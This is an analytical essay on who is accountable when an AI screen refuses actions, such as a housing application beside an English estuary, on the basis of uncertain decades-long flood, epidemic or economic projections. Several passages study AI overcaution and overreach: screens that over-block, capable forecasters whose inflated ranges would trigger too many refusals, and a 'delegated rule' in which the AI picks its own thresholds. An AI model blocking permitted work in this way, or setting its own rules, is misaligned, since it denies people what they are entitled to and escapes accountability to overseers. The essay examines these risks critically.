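# Accountability when an AI blocks actions on the strength of uncertain long-range model projections

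## What does it mean for an AI to block an action because of a forecast?

Public bodies and companies have long used computer projections to decide what to refuse. For example, a planning authority turns down houses on a low coast, a bank supervisor limits a bank's dividends after a stress test, and an insurer declines to cover a house with a bad wildfire score. Software already does part of this work and could come to do all of it, from running the model to comparing the result with a limit and issuing the refusal. A *block* is an automated system's decision to refuse, withhold or halt an action that someone else wants to take. Its *affected parties* are the people, firms or communities that it burdens or is meant to protect. Accountability is hard because experts dispute the models, the harm is years away, and nobody may ever see the harm if the block works.

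In an invented case, a developer applies in 2026 to build forty houses on flat ground beside an English estuary. The council screens applications with an AI that has the authority to refuse them. Within the hour, it rejects the scheme on the grounds that by 2070 a severe tidal surge would flood the ground floors. Nearly everything such an AI would rely on already exists.

### The chain behind the refusal

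The chain starts with data on ground heights, tides, and the position and height of sea walls. Much of this belongs to the Environment Agency, the public body that manages flood risk in England, and the developer adds a survey of the site. The data go into a model, a set of equations that calculates how deep the water would be across a piece of ground during a high tide and a storm. The Agency largely controls the models too. According to *PPG Flood Risk update FAQs January 2023* (2023), a guide from the Town and Country Planning Association, the Agency has many detailed hydraulic models, lets planners and developers use them for free, and usually includes runs that account for climate change.

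The projected height of the sea in 2070 comes from the Met Office's national climate projections, known as UKCP18, because a hydraulic model cannot supply it. The projection depends on a *scenario*, a set of assumptions about future conditions that modellers feed into a model. For its climate maps, *Rivers and Sea defended and undefended flood risk extents*, the Agency chose RCP8.5, a pathway written by international researchers in which greenhouse-gas emissions keep rising for most of the century. The Agency also assumes that today's flood defences will keep working as they do now. High emissions raise the projected water level, but working defences reduce the projected flooding, so it would be wrong to call the maps simply cautious.

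The Met Office gives a range of sea levels from an *ensemble*, a collection of model runs with differing outcomes. Someone has to pick a point in that range. *Flood risk assessments*, the official guidance, uses percentiles to set climate allowances, the amounts that planners add to today's flows and water levels. Half of the projections exceed the central allowance, 30% exceed the higher central one and 5% exceed the upper end. The Agency's maps use the central allowance for rivers and the upper end, a stricter test, for the sea, because the science of sea level rise is so uncertain and the Agency prefers to be precautionary.

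A *decision rule* is the procedure for using projections to decide whether to allow or block an action, and here ministers write it. Under the government's planning guidance, *Flood risk and coastal change*, a council has to check whether lower-risk sites are available and whether the scheme can be safe throughout its lifetime without increasing flood risk elsewhere. If a scheme does not meet these tests, the council should not allow it. Councils also have some control, because they prepare the strategic flood risk assessments that show which sites count as lower-risk.

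The rule has to define "safe" with a number, the *threshold*, which is the level of estimated risk above which it blocks. For tidal flooding, the same guidance, in *Planning Practice Guidance Flood Risk and Coastal Change* (2025), sets the test at a flood with a 0.5% chance of happening in any one year, plus an allowance for climate change. If that chance holds steady and the years are independent, the probability of at least one such flood in a century is $1-0.995^{100}$, or about 39%. A century is the right period to use for houses because Swale Borough Council's *Undertaking Sequential and Exception Tests for Planning Applications in Swale* (2026) gives the lifetime of housing as at least 100 years, against 75 for other buildings. Houses that a council approves in 2026 therefore have to be safe until 2126, and in 2070 they would be 44 years old.

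The block itself comes last, and this link belongs to the council and to whichever company built its screen.

A made-up calculation shows how one of the middle links can decide the outcome. Suppose the ground floors stand at 5.0 metres above the standard height datum. The test flood in 2070 reaches 4.9 metres with the higher central allowance and 5.2 metres with the upper end allowance. The scheme therefore passes or fails depending on which percentile an official chose, though the estuary is the same in both cases. A developer who objects to the refusal might be disputing the science or the policy, and no one could tell which from the screen's one-line reason.

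### Projection, prediction and deep uncertainty

That one-line reason reads like a prediction, a claim about what will happen. The chain produces a *projection*, a claim about what would happen if stated assumptions held, such as that emissions follow RCP8.5, the walls stay up, and the ice sheets respond as they do in the model. The government blurs the difference in *Flood and coastal risk projects, schemes and strategies*, which calls its allowances "predictions of the anticipated change" and then explains that they rest on the UK climate change projections. The difference matters because a 95th percentile here is a share of model runs, which does not mean the real sea has a 95% chance of staying below the line.

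Getting from projections to a prediction takes one more ingredient. Write *F* for a flood at the site, *s* for a scenario and *m* for a model. Then

$$P(F)=\sum_{s,m}P(F\mid s,m)\,P(s,m)$$

The chain supplies the first factor on the right, the chance of a flood given a scenario and a model. There is no agreed figure for the second factor, the probability that the world follows that scenario and behaves like that model.

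The economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty in 1921. He used "risk" for cases where people can work out a probability, from theory or past frequencies, and "uncertainty" for cases where they have no basis for one. Surges at the estuary today are mostly risk in Knight's sense, because tide gauges provide a long record of how often they happen. No past century resembles the one ahead, so the sea level in 2100 falls mostly under uncertainty.

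Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed methods for dealing with *deep uncertainty*, a broader condition in which experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities of its outcomes. Unlike Knight's definition, this one includes disagreement. The developer's hydrologist and the Agency's may each have a defensible model, even if both have the same information. Often they will disagree because of *structural uncertainty*, which is doubt about whether a model's equations represent the right processes, such as how ice sheets break up. This is separate from doubt about the numbers that go into the model.

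Deep uncertainty is a problem for an automated screen because the screen has to compare a number with a threshold, and there is no agreed number to use. The screen can still return an answer only because somebody settled the disagreement beforehand by choosing a pathway and a percentile.

### Who must explain, and to whom

Most discussions of AI use the word "accountability" loosely. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the public administration scholar Mark Bovens (2007) complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and defined it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which might be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences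 distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. Those consequences can include a forced resignation or a veto over the decision, as well as fines.

On this definition the screen cannot be the actor, because Bovens has individuals and organisations in mind. Software could give detailed reasons for a decision, but it has no post, licence or money to lose. Keeping a good log does not make anyone accountable either. Google DeepMind is helping to build an AI tool for English planning officers, and Larter and Thacker (2026) write in *Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning* that it records every step of its work, which gives an audit trail "to ensure accountability". Bovens would call that transparency, which is useful and even necessary, but not enough until a forum reads the log and somebody could face consequences if the forum finds fault.

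English planning does have such a forum in the Planning Inspectorate, where an applicant can appeal and the council has to defend its refusal. But the council controls only the last step in the chain, so it would be defending numbers that the Met Office, the Environment Agency and ministers chose. London Assembly's *AI planning tools rolled out across London boroughs* (2026) covers an inquiry into AI by a planning committee, which is a weaker kind of forum. Such a committee can ask questions and publish its findings, but it mostly leaves the consequences to others. Bovens accepts that arrangement for ombudsmen and audit offices.

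*An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who lists "establishing facts and assigning causality" among the tasks of accountability, but in the estuary case the central fact to establish is an event that has not happened yet.

### Four degrees of automation

Who has to explain a refusal depends on how much of it the software carried out. The range divides into four degrees.

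| Degree | What happens at the estuary | Who could stop a mistaken refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Advice: the model informs an official | An officer reads the flood projection and decides | The officer |
| Default: the model sets an outcome that an official may override | The screen marks the file "decline" and an officer can change it | The officer, if the officer looks |
| Trigger: a rule written in advance brings on the restriction | Any projected depth above a set figure means automatic refusal | The author of the rule beforehand, or an appeal body afterwards |
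| Delegated rule: the AI chooses the rule as well as applying it | The screen settles which percentile, lifetime and depth count as unacceptable | An appeal body, once it has worked out what the rule was |

The example of AI giving advice is the closest in subject to the estuary case. Lepone (2025), in *Council launches AI-informed flood planning trial*, reported that Northumberland County Council had more than £725,000 in government funding to test AI on the flood risk assessments submitted with planning applications, with experts supervising each part of the project.

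The planning tool that Google DeepMind is helping to build gives a default recommendation that a human can change. Faculty, one of its developers, explains in *How we’re building AI to help fix the English planning system* that the software recommends accepting an application, accepting it with conditions or declining it, and that the planning officer may amend or overrule the recommendation. The government's June 2026 announcement, *AI tool to slash planning decision times*, promised that a qualified planning officer would review and approve every assessment. The trial of the tool, now called PlanAssist, is expanding to 15 councils for twelve months of use on live applications, according to Urbanist Architecture's *Will AI really speed up planning applications?* (2026). *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (Larter and Thacker, 2026) says the tool cuts assessment time by up to 58%. It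 handles extensions and loft conversions, which are very different from a decision about forty houses that depends on projections of the sea in 2070.

A default can gradually become something stronger without anyone deciding that it should. *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026), from the housing ministry (MHCLG), describes the officer as the key decision maker, and also gives "near instant processing for routine decisions" as the ministry's long-term goal. Both can be true only if checking takes almost no time, which makes it hard to distinguish from approval without a check. Omissions are the particular worry. As Urbanist Architecture points out, an officer can correct a misquoted policy once someone notices it, but a report that omits a constraint may still look complete.

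Germany's "emergency brake" of 2021 was a trigger that imposed pandemic restrictions on a district once recorded infections passed a threshold set by statute. The delegated rule exists mainly in proposals for AI guardrails, which would check another AI's planned action before it took effect and could reject it.

As of December 2026, no known public account describes a deployed AI that blocks actions on its own authority because of decades-long projections. This is fairly weak evidence that none exists, because the accounts that are easy to find mostly concern English planning, and private insurers and lenders have little reason to publish how their screens work. Permit tools elsewhere seem to have a more limited role. The Irish Examiner's *We can’t afford to ignore AI when it comes to planning processes* describes Honolulu's CivCheck, which helps applicants put together a complete file before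 the city reviews it, and a similar tool in Los Angeles.

People already block actions because of forecasts. A tribunal in Victoria, Australia, turned down seaside apartments near the township of Toora partly because of possible sea level rise. According to the case summary in InforMEA, a database of environmental law, the tribunal noted that there was no established method for including sea level rise in planning decisions. It could still reason from the facts of the case. An AI screen in the same position would have no threshold to apply unless it set its own, as it would under the delegated rule.

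### Why the long range matters

Automated refusals work fairly well when mistakes surface quickly. If a bank's fraud filter blocks a genuine card payment, the customer calls the same afternoon, and the bank can count such calls and adjust the filter. The estuary screen gets no such quick feedback. The high and low projections for sea level lie close together for the first few decades, and by the time tide gauges can show which one the sea is following, the screen could have repeated one mistake across thousands of applications. Even then, nobody could observe whether the houses it blocked would have been damaged.

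The flood model also can't be tested at the range that matters. Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026) gives an example of how an error can go unnoticed without an outside check. Developers train a self-driving car in a simulated city that understates how slippery roads get in rain, then test it in the same simulation. The car passes, and the error shows up only on a real wet road. The example concerns AI models of physical surroundings, but the same problem applies to climate projections. If the council audits its screen by checking whether the refusals match the flood model's output, the screen will score well no matter how wrong the flood model is. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford HAI calls for rigorous field testing until better measures exist, which is sensible for cars but impossible for a sea level in 2070.

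The gains and losses also fall on different people. The developer, the landowner and the families who would have moved in lose now. The people who would have been living there in 2070 gain, but many of them are not yet born and none can turn up at the appeal. A council that adjusted its screen in response to complaints would hear only from people it had refused, and might make the screen too lenient. Its officials could just as well make it too strict, because they would never be embarrassed by flooding in a scheme they had refused. It isn't clear which tendency would be stronger.

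Accountability in Bovens's sense means that actors answer to a forum after the fact. Here that could mean waiting 44 years, when the officers will have retired and the company behind the screen may no longer exist. To hold anyone accountable while they can still face consequences, a forum has to judge the block on what the council and its suppliers had good reason to believe when they made it.

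## How far ahead can climate, epidemic and economic models be trusted?

The track record of similar models partly determines what a council had good reason to believe in 2026, and that record varies widely. Climate models have projected the world's average temperature well for several decades ahead. During the COVID-19 pandemic, forecasts of deaths lost much of their accuracy within a month, and economists' growth forecasts have had little value beyond about 18 months. The estuary screen needs the height of an extreme tide at one place 44 years from now, which none of these records covers.

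### Four sources of error

A projection has four main sources of error. The first is its starting conditions, the state of the world when the model run begins. Nobody knows exactly how many people have a virus today, for instance. The second is its parameters, the numbers inside the equations, such as how many others each patient infects. The third is structural uncertainty, which is doubt about the equations themselves, and the fourth is a scenario that never comes about.

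These errors grow at different speeds. If infections double every seven days but a modeller assumes six, the projection will be 1.6 times the true figure after four weeks and ten times after twenty. If the modeller has the right doubling time but miscounts today's infections by 10%, the projection stays 10% off for as long as growth stays exponential. In weather forecasting, by contrast, tiny errors in today's measurements of the air grow until, after about two weeks, a forecast for a particular day is nearly worthless.

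Climate modellers can look beyond the two-week limit on weather forecasts because they project averages over decades, for which the weather on any one day hardly matters. In 2009 the climate scientists Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton compared the uncertainties that remain. For global temperature, the largest source in the first decade or so is natural swings such as El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. Over the next few decades it is differences between models, and by the end of the century it is the choice of emissions scenario. In their 2011 study of regional rainfall, the scenario contributed little at any horizon, and nearly all the uncertainty came from natural swings and model differences. A developer fighting a refusal over river flooding may therefore do better to question the model than the emissions scenario.

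### Climate: good for the globe, weak for the town

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, the earliest from 1970, with observations up to 2017. Nobody could have tuned the models to fit the outcome, because the projections came first. Ten of the 17 were consistent with observations, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

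A projection can miss because the physics was wrong, or because people emitted more or less than the modellers had assumed. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues looked at warming per unit of *forcing*, the change that human activity makes to the planet's energy balance, in watts per square metre. For each projection, and for the real world, they calculated

$$\text{TCR}_{\text{implied}}=F_{2\times}\,\frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}$$

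where $\Delta T$ is the change in temperature, $\Delta F$ is the change in forcing and $F_{2\times}$ is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, about 3.7. The result is roughly the warming that a doubling would bring while the climate is still adjusting. On this measure 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. James Hansen's team at NASA, for example, published three scenarios in 1988 and thought the middle one perhaps the most plausible. It ran too warm, but its warming per unit of forcing agreed with the record. The physics was sound and the scenario was off. In the estuary case the Met Office would have to defend the physics and the Environment Agency the scenario.

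This is strong evidence, though a little weaker than the count suggests. A projection can easily pass such a test when the record is short or noisy, and some of the 1970s projections were right partly by luck, because two errors roughly cancelled. They ignored the time the deep ocean takes to warm up, which made them too sensitive, and they left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low.

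Climate models' success at projecting global temperature doesn't carry over to one town's rainfall. In a global average, a cold spell in one region can cancel a warm spell in another, and the average is constrained by the balance between the energy arriving from the Sun and the energy leaving. A town's rainfall instead depends on storm tracks, hills and coastlines, and many of these features are smaller than the grid squares of a global model, which are often about 100 kilometres wide.

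Climate models can be wrong even about regions far larger than a town. Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, report that physics-based models overestimate recent warming high in the tropical atmosphere by almost a factor of two, even when given observed sea surface temperatures. Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026), in *AIMIP Phase 1*, found that an established model from an American government laboratory did not fully reproduce how rainfall over the tropical Pacific changed between 1979 and 2014. They add that the model may not be at fault, because their reference, a reconstruction of past weather called ERA5, disagrees with other rainfall records about the trend. Such disagreement makes rainfall projections hard to assess.

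### Epidemics: weeks, or months while the scenario holds

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts began collecting weekly forecasts in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. By May 2022 the hub held forecasts from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, graded the 28 models that had submitted enough forecasts of deaths over 79 weeks. Their score penalises a forecast for giving a wide range and for missing the outcome.

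By that score, error was about 76% higher four weeks ahead than one week ahead. Only two teams forecast twenty weeks ahead for every state, and their error at that range was 2.9 to 4 times their one-week error. Many models were still useful at four weeks. Nineteen beat a naive forecast that deaths would stay at their current level, compared with eleven at one week, because the naive forecast got worse faster than the models did.

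Interval coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated range, worsened less than error did. For most models it changed little between one and four weeks ahead. A 95% interval should contain the outcome 95% of the time, but most of the ranges were too narrow to begin with. Only the ensemble, which combined all the eligible models, and one individual model came within five percentage points of the target. The 95% intervals of three models contained the outcome less than half the time.

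The forecasts were less accurate in some weeks than these averages suggest. The models generally forecast too few deaths when deaths were climbing and too many when they were falling. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes, and the shortfall was generally larger for forecasts four weeks ahead than for those one week ahead. An automated rule would also be most likely to impose or lift a restriction in the weeks when deaths were climbing or falling.

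A sister project, the Scenario Modeling Hub, projected what would happen over the next three to twelve months under each of four scenarios, such as high or low vaccine uptake. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed its 14 public rounds. In seven of them, a change in the dominant variant invalidated the assumptions. Unforeseen variants became dominant an average of 22 weeks into the projection, with a median of 16. The Hub also needed about five weeks to publish results after agreeing on scenarios, and it cancelled one round before release because Omicron arrived so fast.

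Howerton and colleagues then graded only the weeks in which a scenario was still close to reality, which excludes most of the error caused by wrong assumptions. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained about 79% of outcomes, while a typical single model's contained only about 40%. The ensemble's central projection showed an increase in just 24% of the periods when cases, hospital admissions or deaths were rising. Before the Delta wave, the scenarios assumed roughly the right transmissibility for the variant, but the projections still missed the wave's timing and size. Howerton and colleagues suspect that vaccine protection faded unexpectedly fast and that people changed their behaviour during the early-summer lull.

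Uncertainty about parameters and behaviour limits an epidemic projection within weeks, and the scenario it assumes often fails within about five months. In global temperature projections, the scenario takes most of a century to become the main source of uncertainty. A rule that treated both kinds of projection alike because both came with a 95% range would be seriously mistaken.

### Economics: little skill beyond two years

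Economic forecasters don't know the current state of the economy exactly, because statisticians keep revising national output figures long after first publishing them. In *How Far Ahead Can We Forecast?* (2007), Gultekin Isiklar and Kajal Lahiri studied professional growth forecasts for 18 developed countries and found that the forecasts had little value more than 18 months ahead.

Beyond two years, growth forecasts also tend to be too optimistic. *Growth—Now and Forever?* (Giang Ho and Paolo Mauro, 2014) compared the International Monetary Fund's forecasts with the outcomes and found that this optimism increased at longer horizons, partly because forecasters expected fast-growing countries to keep growing fast. Growth is much less persistent than that. *Good Policy or Good Luck?* (William Easterly and colleagues, 1993) found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3 between countries' growth in one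 decade and in the next. Over the estuary's 44 years, an economy growing by 1.5% a year becomes 1.9 times as large, and one growing by 2.5% becomes almost three times as large. At this range the structure of the model and the scenario matter most, since nobody has dependable equations for technology or politics.

Climate-economy models, also called integrated assessment models, combine a growth projection, a simple climate model and a *damage function*, an equation that converts warming into lost income. In the 2016 version of DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's model, the percentage of world income lost is about 0.236 times the square of the warming in degrees Celsius. Three degrees of warming therefore costs about 2% of income, and six degrees about 8.5%.

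In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), the economist Robert Pindyck called these models "close to useless" for policy analysis. He objected that modellers make up their damage functions with no basis in theory or data, and that the models cannot be used to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which he thought mattered most. Results also depend heavily on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a model marks down future losses, and Pindyck considers the choice of rate arbitrary. A flood that causes £1 million of damage in 2070 counts as a loss of about £520,000 today at 1.5%, but about £180,000 at 4%. Economists have since tried to estimate damages from data, with mixed results. *Nature* published one prominent estimate in 2024 and retracted it the following year.

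John Weyant, who runs a long-standing forum for comparing such models at Stanford University, defended them in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change* (2017). He values them for conditional reasoning, such as working out which policy costs less if certain assumptions hold, and which assumptions change the answer. This is a reasonable defence of the models as aids to thinking, but it does little to justify an automated screen that would refuse somebody because of a single figure from a model. Pindyck's objections apply almost in full to that use.

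### Does a small error in the equations ruin the probabilities?

Forecasters usually deal with uncertainty by giving probabilities in place of a single number. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, argue that this stops working if the equations are even slightly wrong. Their example is a fish pond. Let $\rho$ be the density of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold. A novice believes that next week's density will be

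$$u=4\rho(1-\rho)$$

The true law rearranges to $u-0.02\,u(1-u)$. The two answers never differ by more than 0.005 in a single week, so the novice's model is excellent by any ordinary standard.

Frigg and colleagues took 1,024 starting densities, all compatible with the same slightly imprecise measurement, and ran each forward under both laws. The two sets of results overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks, but hardly at all after eight. By then the novice was giving high probabilities to densities that did not occur and very low ones to the density that did. Someone with the right equation and the same measurement would still have had sensible probabilities. The researchers call the damage from slightly wrong equations the "hawkmoth effect", after the better-known butterfly effect, in which small errors in starting conditions grow. Running a model from many starting points addresses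 the butterfly effect, but they see no comparable remedy for the hawkmoth effect.

Frigg (2015), in *Local High-Resolution Climate Projections*, made the same criticism of UKCP09, the national projections that preceded the UKCP18 set in the estuary chain. On this view, using several models doesn't help, because comparing them with one another doesn't show how far they all are from the truth.

In *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments* (2016), Winsberg and Goodwin reject this attempt to cast doubt on so many models with one general argument. Winsberg and other co-authors have since argued that one pair of equations whose forecasts drift apart doesn't show that most small errors distort forecasts so badly. They also object to the appeal Frigg's group makes to structural instability, the mathematical property that a small change to the equations can alter the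 overall pattern of behaviour. Knowing that a model has this property isn't enough to work out how quickly two forecasts will separate, or by how much.

The pond also shows that a model's reliability depends heavily on what it is used to forecast. Over the long run, the density averages 0.5 under the novice's law, for almost any starting point, and about 0.4975 under the true law. The novice's forecast for week eight is useless, but the long-run average is off by only half of one per cent. Climate projections mostly concern averages and frequencies, so they may be much more reliable than the week-eight result suggests. They could still be wrong, because a mistake about how ice sheets break up could shift the average itself.

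In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (2022), Frigg and Smith replied that their critics' arguments fail. They claim there that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error limits how good its probabilities can be. Their 2014 claim covered any nonlinear model with the slightest structural error. The disagreement now looks narrower, and is about whether a particular climate model is unstable in a way that affects the quantity someone wants to project. That remains an open question for the large models behind national projections.

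### Adequate for what?

In *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* (2009), the philosopher of science Wendy Parker argued that scientists should ask whether a climate model is adequate for a stated purpose rather than whether it is true, since every such model contains known falsehoods. Parker's *Model Evaluation: An Adequacy-for-Purpose View* (2020) adds that adequacy also depends on who is using the model, by what method and in what circumstances. A model could be adequate for estimating global warming to within half a degree but inadequate for predicting anything about the estuary.

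When a model is used to block an action, the purpose it is judged against has to include that decision. In the made-up estuary figures, the scheme passed by only ten centimetres on one percentile and failed on another. A model that can't be relied on to within about ten centimetres is inadequate for deciding that application. If the floors were two metres lower, the same model would be adequate, because every plausible run would put them under water. Nobody can therefore certify a flood model once for all the applications a screen will handle. The screen would have to compare the model's likely error with the margin in each case and refer close cases to somebody else.

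Parker's test does not settle what counts as evidence that a model is adequate. A good fit to past data supports a model's adequacy for 2070 only if there is reason to think that an inadequate model would have fitted the past badly. Physics provides such a reason for global temperature, but it is much harder to find one for models that learned their behaviour from the same past data.

### AI has made projections cheaper

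AI has greatly reduced the computing time a projection takes, but there is little sign so far that it has extended how far ahead projections can be trusted. The main development in climate work is the *emulator*, a neural network that learns from past weather records or the output of older models how the atmosphere or ocean changes from one time step to the next. Emulators run hundreds of times faster than physics-based models, according to Baxter and colleagues. Modellers can therefore run simulations from far more starting points and better estimate natural swings. Extra runs don't correct a structural error that all of them share or show which scenario will come about.

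Henn and colleagues compared eight AI climate models from six groups. The models learned from weather between 1979 and 2014. The researchers gave them observed sea surface temperatures but not carbon dioxide levels, which rise so steadily that a network can tell the date from them and memorise when events happened. Most models had smaller errors than a conventional one on the historical climate. The researchers then warmed the whole sea surface by two degrees and by four. Physics-based models show extra warming over land when this happens. A version of Google's NeuralGCM, which combines learned components with physical equations, came fairly close to that result, as did one fully learned model. Three of the eight showed the land cooling, which is implausible.

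Warming every ocean equally is an artificial test with no observations to check it against. Past trends are a fairer test. Between 1981 and 2014, the land warmed by 0.96 degrees. Baxter and colleagues found that physics-based models mostly simulated between 0.63 and 1.06 degrees of warming, while AI models ranged from 0.28 degrees of cooling to 1.18 degrees of warming, even though the observed warming was in their training data. The best AI models did as well as the physics-based ones, and a couple were more accurate high in the tropical atmosphere. But some produced their results in odd ways. When the researchers held carbon dioxide constant in one emulator that uses it as an input, the warming over land disappeared, whereas physics-based models keep most of it because the warmer sea heats the land. Another emulator reproduced a regular cycle of stratospheric winds only for the years it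 had trained on.

Researchers can look for this kind of weakness without waiting decades. In *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) use the seasons as a stand-in for climate change. They trained up to 200 small networks to estimate rainfall in the cool season and tested them in the warm one. They also trained the same designs on data from 1979–1988 and tested them on data from 2019–2025. In three of four regions, the designs that performed better across seasons also performed better across decades. The leading emulators that combine machine learning with physics got significantly worse under similar seasonal tests. Splitting the problem along physical lines recovered a good part of the lost performance, so the weakness may be partly fixable.

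*Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for an ocean emulator, tested on a simulation of the climate of about 6,000 years ago that it had not trained on. The emulator reproduced both the average change and the variability. However, the test deliberately stayed within the range of conditions in the training data, and it compared the emulator with another model's output. The result shows that an emulator can stand in for a slow model with much less computation, but it would also reproduce the slow model's structural errors.

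Language models, a different kind of AI forecaster, have improved quickly at forecasting current events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier update on its ForecastBench test, the best model had an error score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the matter, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions with known answers lean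 towards the shortest horizons, which is a more important limitation for a block based on projections decades ahead.

More capable language models can make worse forecasts at longer horizons. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave about 30 models data from the early weeks of measles outbreaks in American states between 1928 and 1962 and asked for a range of future case numbers. The rank correlation between capability and accuracy was 0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead and −0.41 for forecasts twenty weeks ahead. The more capable models were better at spotting exponential growth and raised the top of their range to follow it, so their forecasts were heavily penalised when the outbreak peaked. In artificial data, the same reversal appeared for epidemics that a public-health measure brought down, but not for straight-line growth that ended in a similar drop.

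When Merrill and colleagues told the models the country and start date of COVID-19 outbreaks, the more capable models were again more accurate. Similar context made no difference for hyperinflation, although the models could nearly always identify the crisis when asked. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, wrote that a currency reform might stabilise them, but then gave central estimates about seven million times too high. Most of these tests limited how much the models could reason before answering, but in a separate test built on a strategy game, the models that did reason showed a stronger reversal. Newer models may do better.

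The fault did not show up when Merrill and colleagues scored the same forecasts on whether a quantity would pass one conventional cutoff. Developers who checked a screen's forecaster only this way could easily miss it. If the screen then blocked an action whenever the upper end of a forecast range crossed a set limit, it would block too many actions.

Testing a language model's forecasts on the distant past cannot replace waiting for real outcomes, because its training data probably includes what happened next. Partly for this reason, *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, is sceptical of claims of superhuman forecasting that rest on questions with known answers. Merrill and colleagues avoided the problem by using simulated worlds and unlabelled numbers. Neither method can establish how well a language model projects the sea level at a particular estuary in 2070.

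## What follows when the models disagree?

A council that distrusted its flood model could run several others alongside it. Suppose it runs ten models of the estuary, and eight project that the ground floors will be under water in 2070. That 80% is the share of models projecting a flood, not the probability of one, although the screen might record it as a probability. If six of those eight are versions of the same code, the council really has five models, and three of them, or 60%, project a flood, although nothing about the estuary has changed. The 60% isn't a probability either, because adding a sixth model could change it again.

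### Why ten models can count as two

Climate science has the same problem on a larger scale. Many projections draw on the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which research groups around the world run the same scenarios through their own models. Its organisers did not design the collection to contain only independent models. Brunner et al. (2021) call such collections "ensembles of opportunity" and note that some of the models branched off from one another or share components. According to *ClimateSet* (2023), the Australian model ACCESS-CM2 uses the same atmospheric model as Britain's HadGEM3 family, and one model has up to 97 runs in the archive while others have one. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* that even groups that write their own code read the same literature and check their models against the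 same data. Emissions scenarios have a similar problem. *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles* (2026) describes them as an unstructured collection, although national climate committees use statistics from them to set targets.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that *n* models have errors of the same typical size, with variance $\sigma^2$, and that *r* is the average correlation between the errors of any two. The error of their average then has variance

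$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)r\bigr]$$

For independent models the variance would be $\sigma^2$ divided by their number. The effective number of independent models is therefore

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Ten models with *r* = 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent models. Thirty count as about 1.9, and adding more at that correlation never brings the total above two. Averaging cancels the errors that models make separately but leaves the ones they share. If all ten estuary models use a ground survey that is 20 centimetres too high, each will predict floods 20 centimetres too shallow, and averaging won't correct the error.

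In the formula, *r* is the correlation between the models' errors, not their outputs. Two excellent models would give nearly identical outputs even if their errors were unrelated, because both would be close to the truth. Nobody can measure the errors for 2070 yet, so 0.5 is an illustration. Modellers can estimate *r* from past errors, but only by assuming that future errors will be related in the same way.

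The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has made a rough allowance for all this. In another presentation, Brunner et al. (2021) explain that the IPCC treated a range covering 90% of the models as having only a 66% chance of containing the real outcome. Two reasons are that the models aren't independent and that they might all leave out the same process. The true uncertainty could also be smaller than the spread of models, because some models are worse than others, and CMIP6, the project's sixth round, had many of the worse ones.

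### The climate models that ran too hot

*Climate sensitivity* is the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually bring. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022) reports that 18% of the CMIP6 models had a sensitivity above five degrees, and that 27% were more sensitive than any model in the previous round. In *Climate simulations*, NASA summarizes Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues (2022) as finding that about a quarter of the models were too sensitive. The exact share depends on the threshold used.

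Scientists identified these "hot models" by checking them against evidence from outside the ensemble. Many of the most sensitive models reproduced the past century's temperatures poorly, and the ones researchers tested on the last ice age simulated that poorly too. A 2020 review led by the climate scientist Steven Sherwood combined historical observations, evidence about ancient climates and studies of physical processes such as cloud formation. It gave a 90% range for sensitivity of 2.2 to 4.9 degrees. On that evidence, the chance of a sensitivity above five degrees is about one in twenty, but nearly one in five models had a sensitivity that high. Treating the share of models as a probability would have overstated the risk more than threefold.

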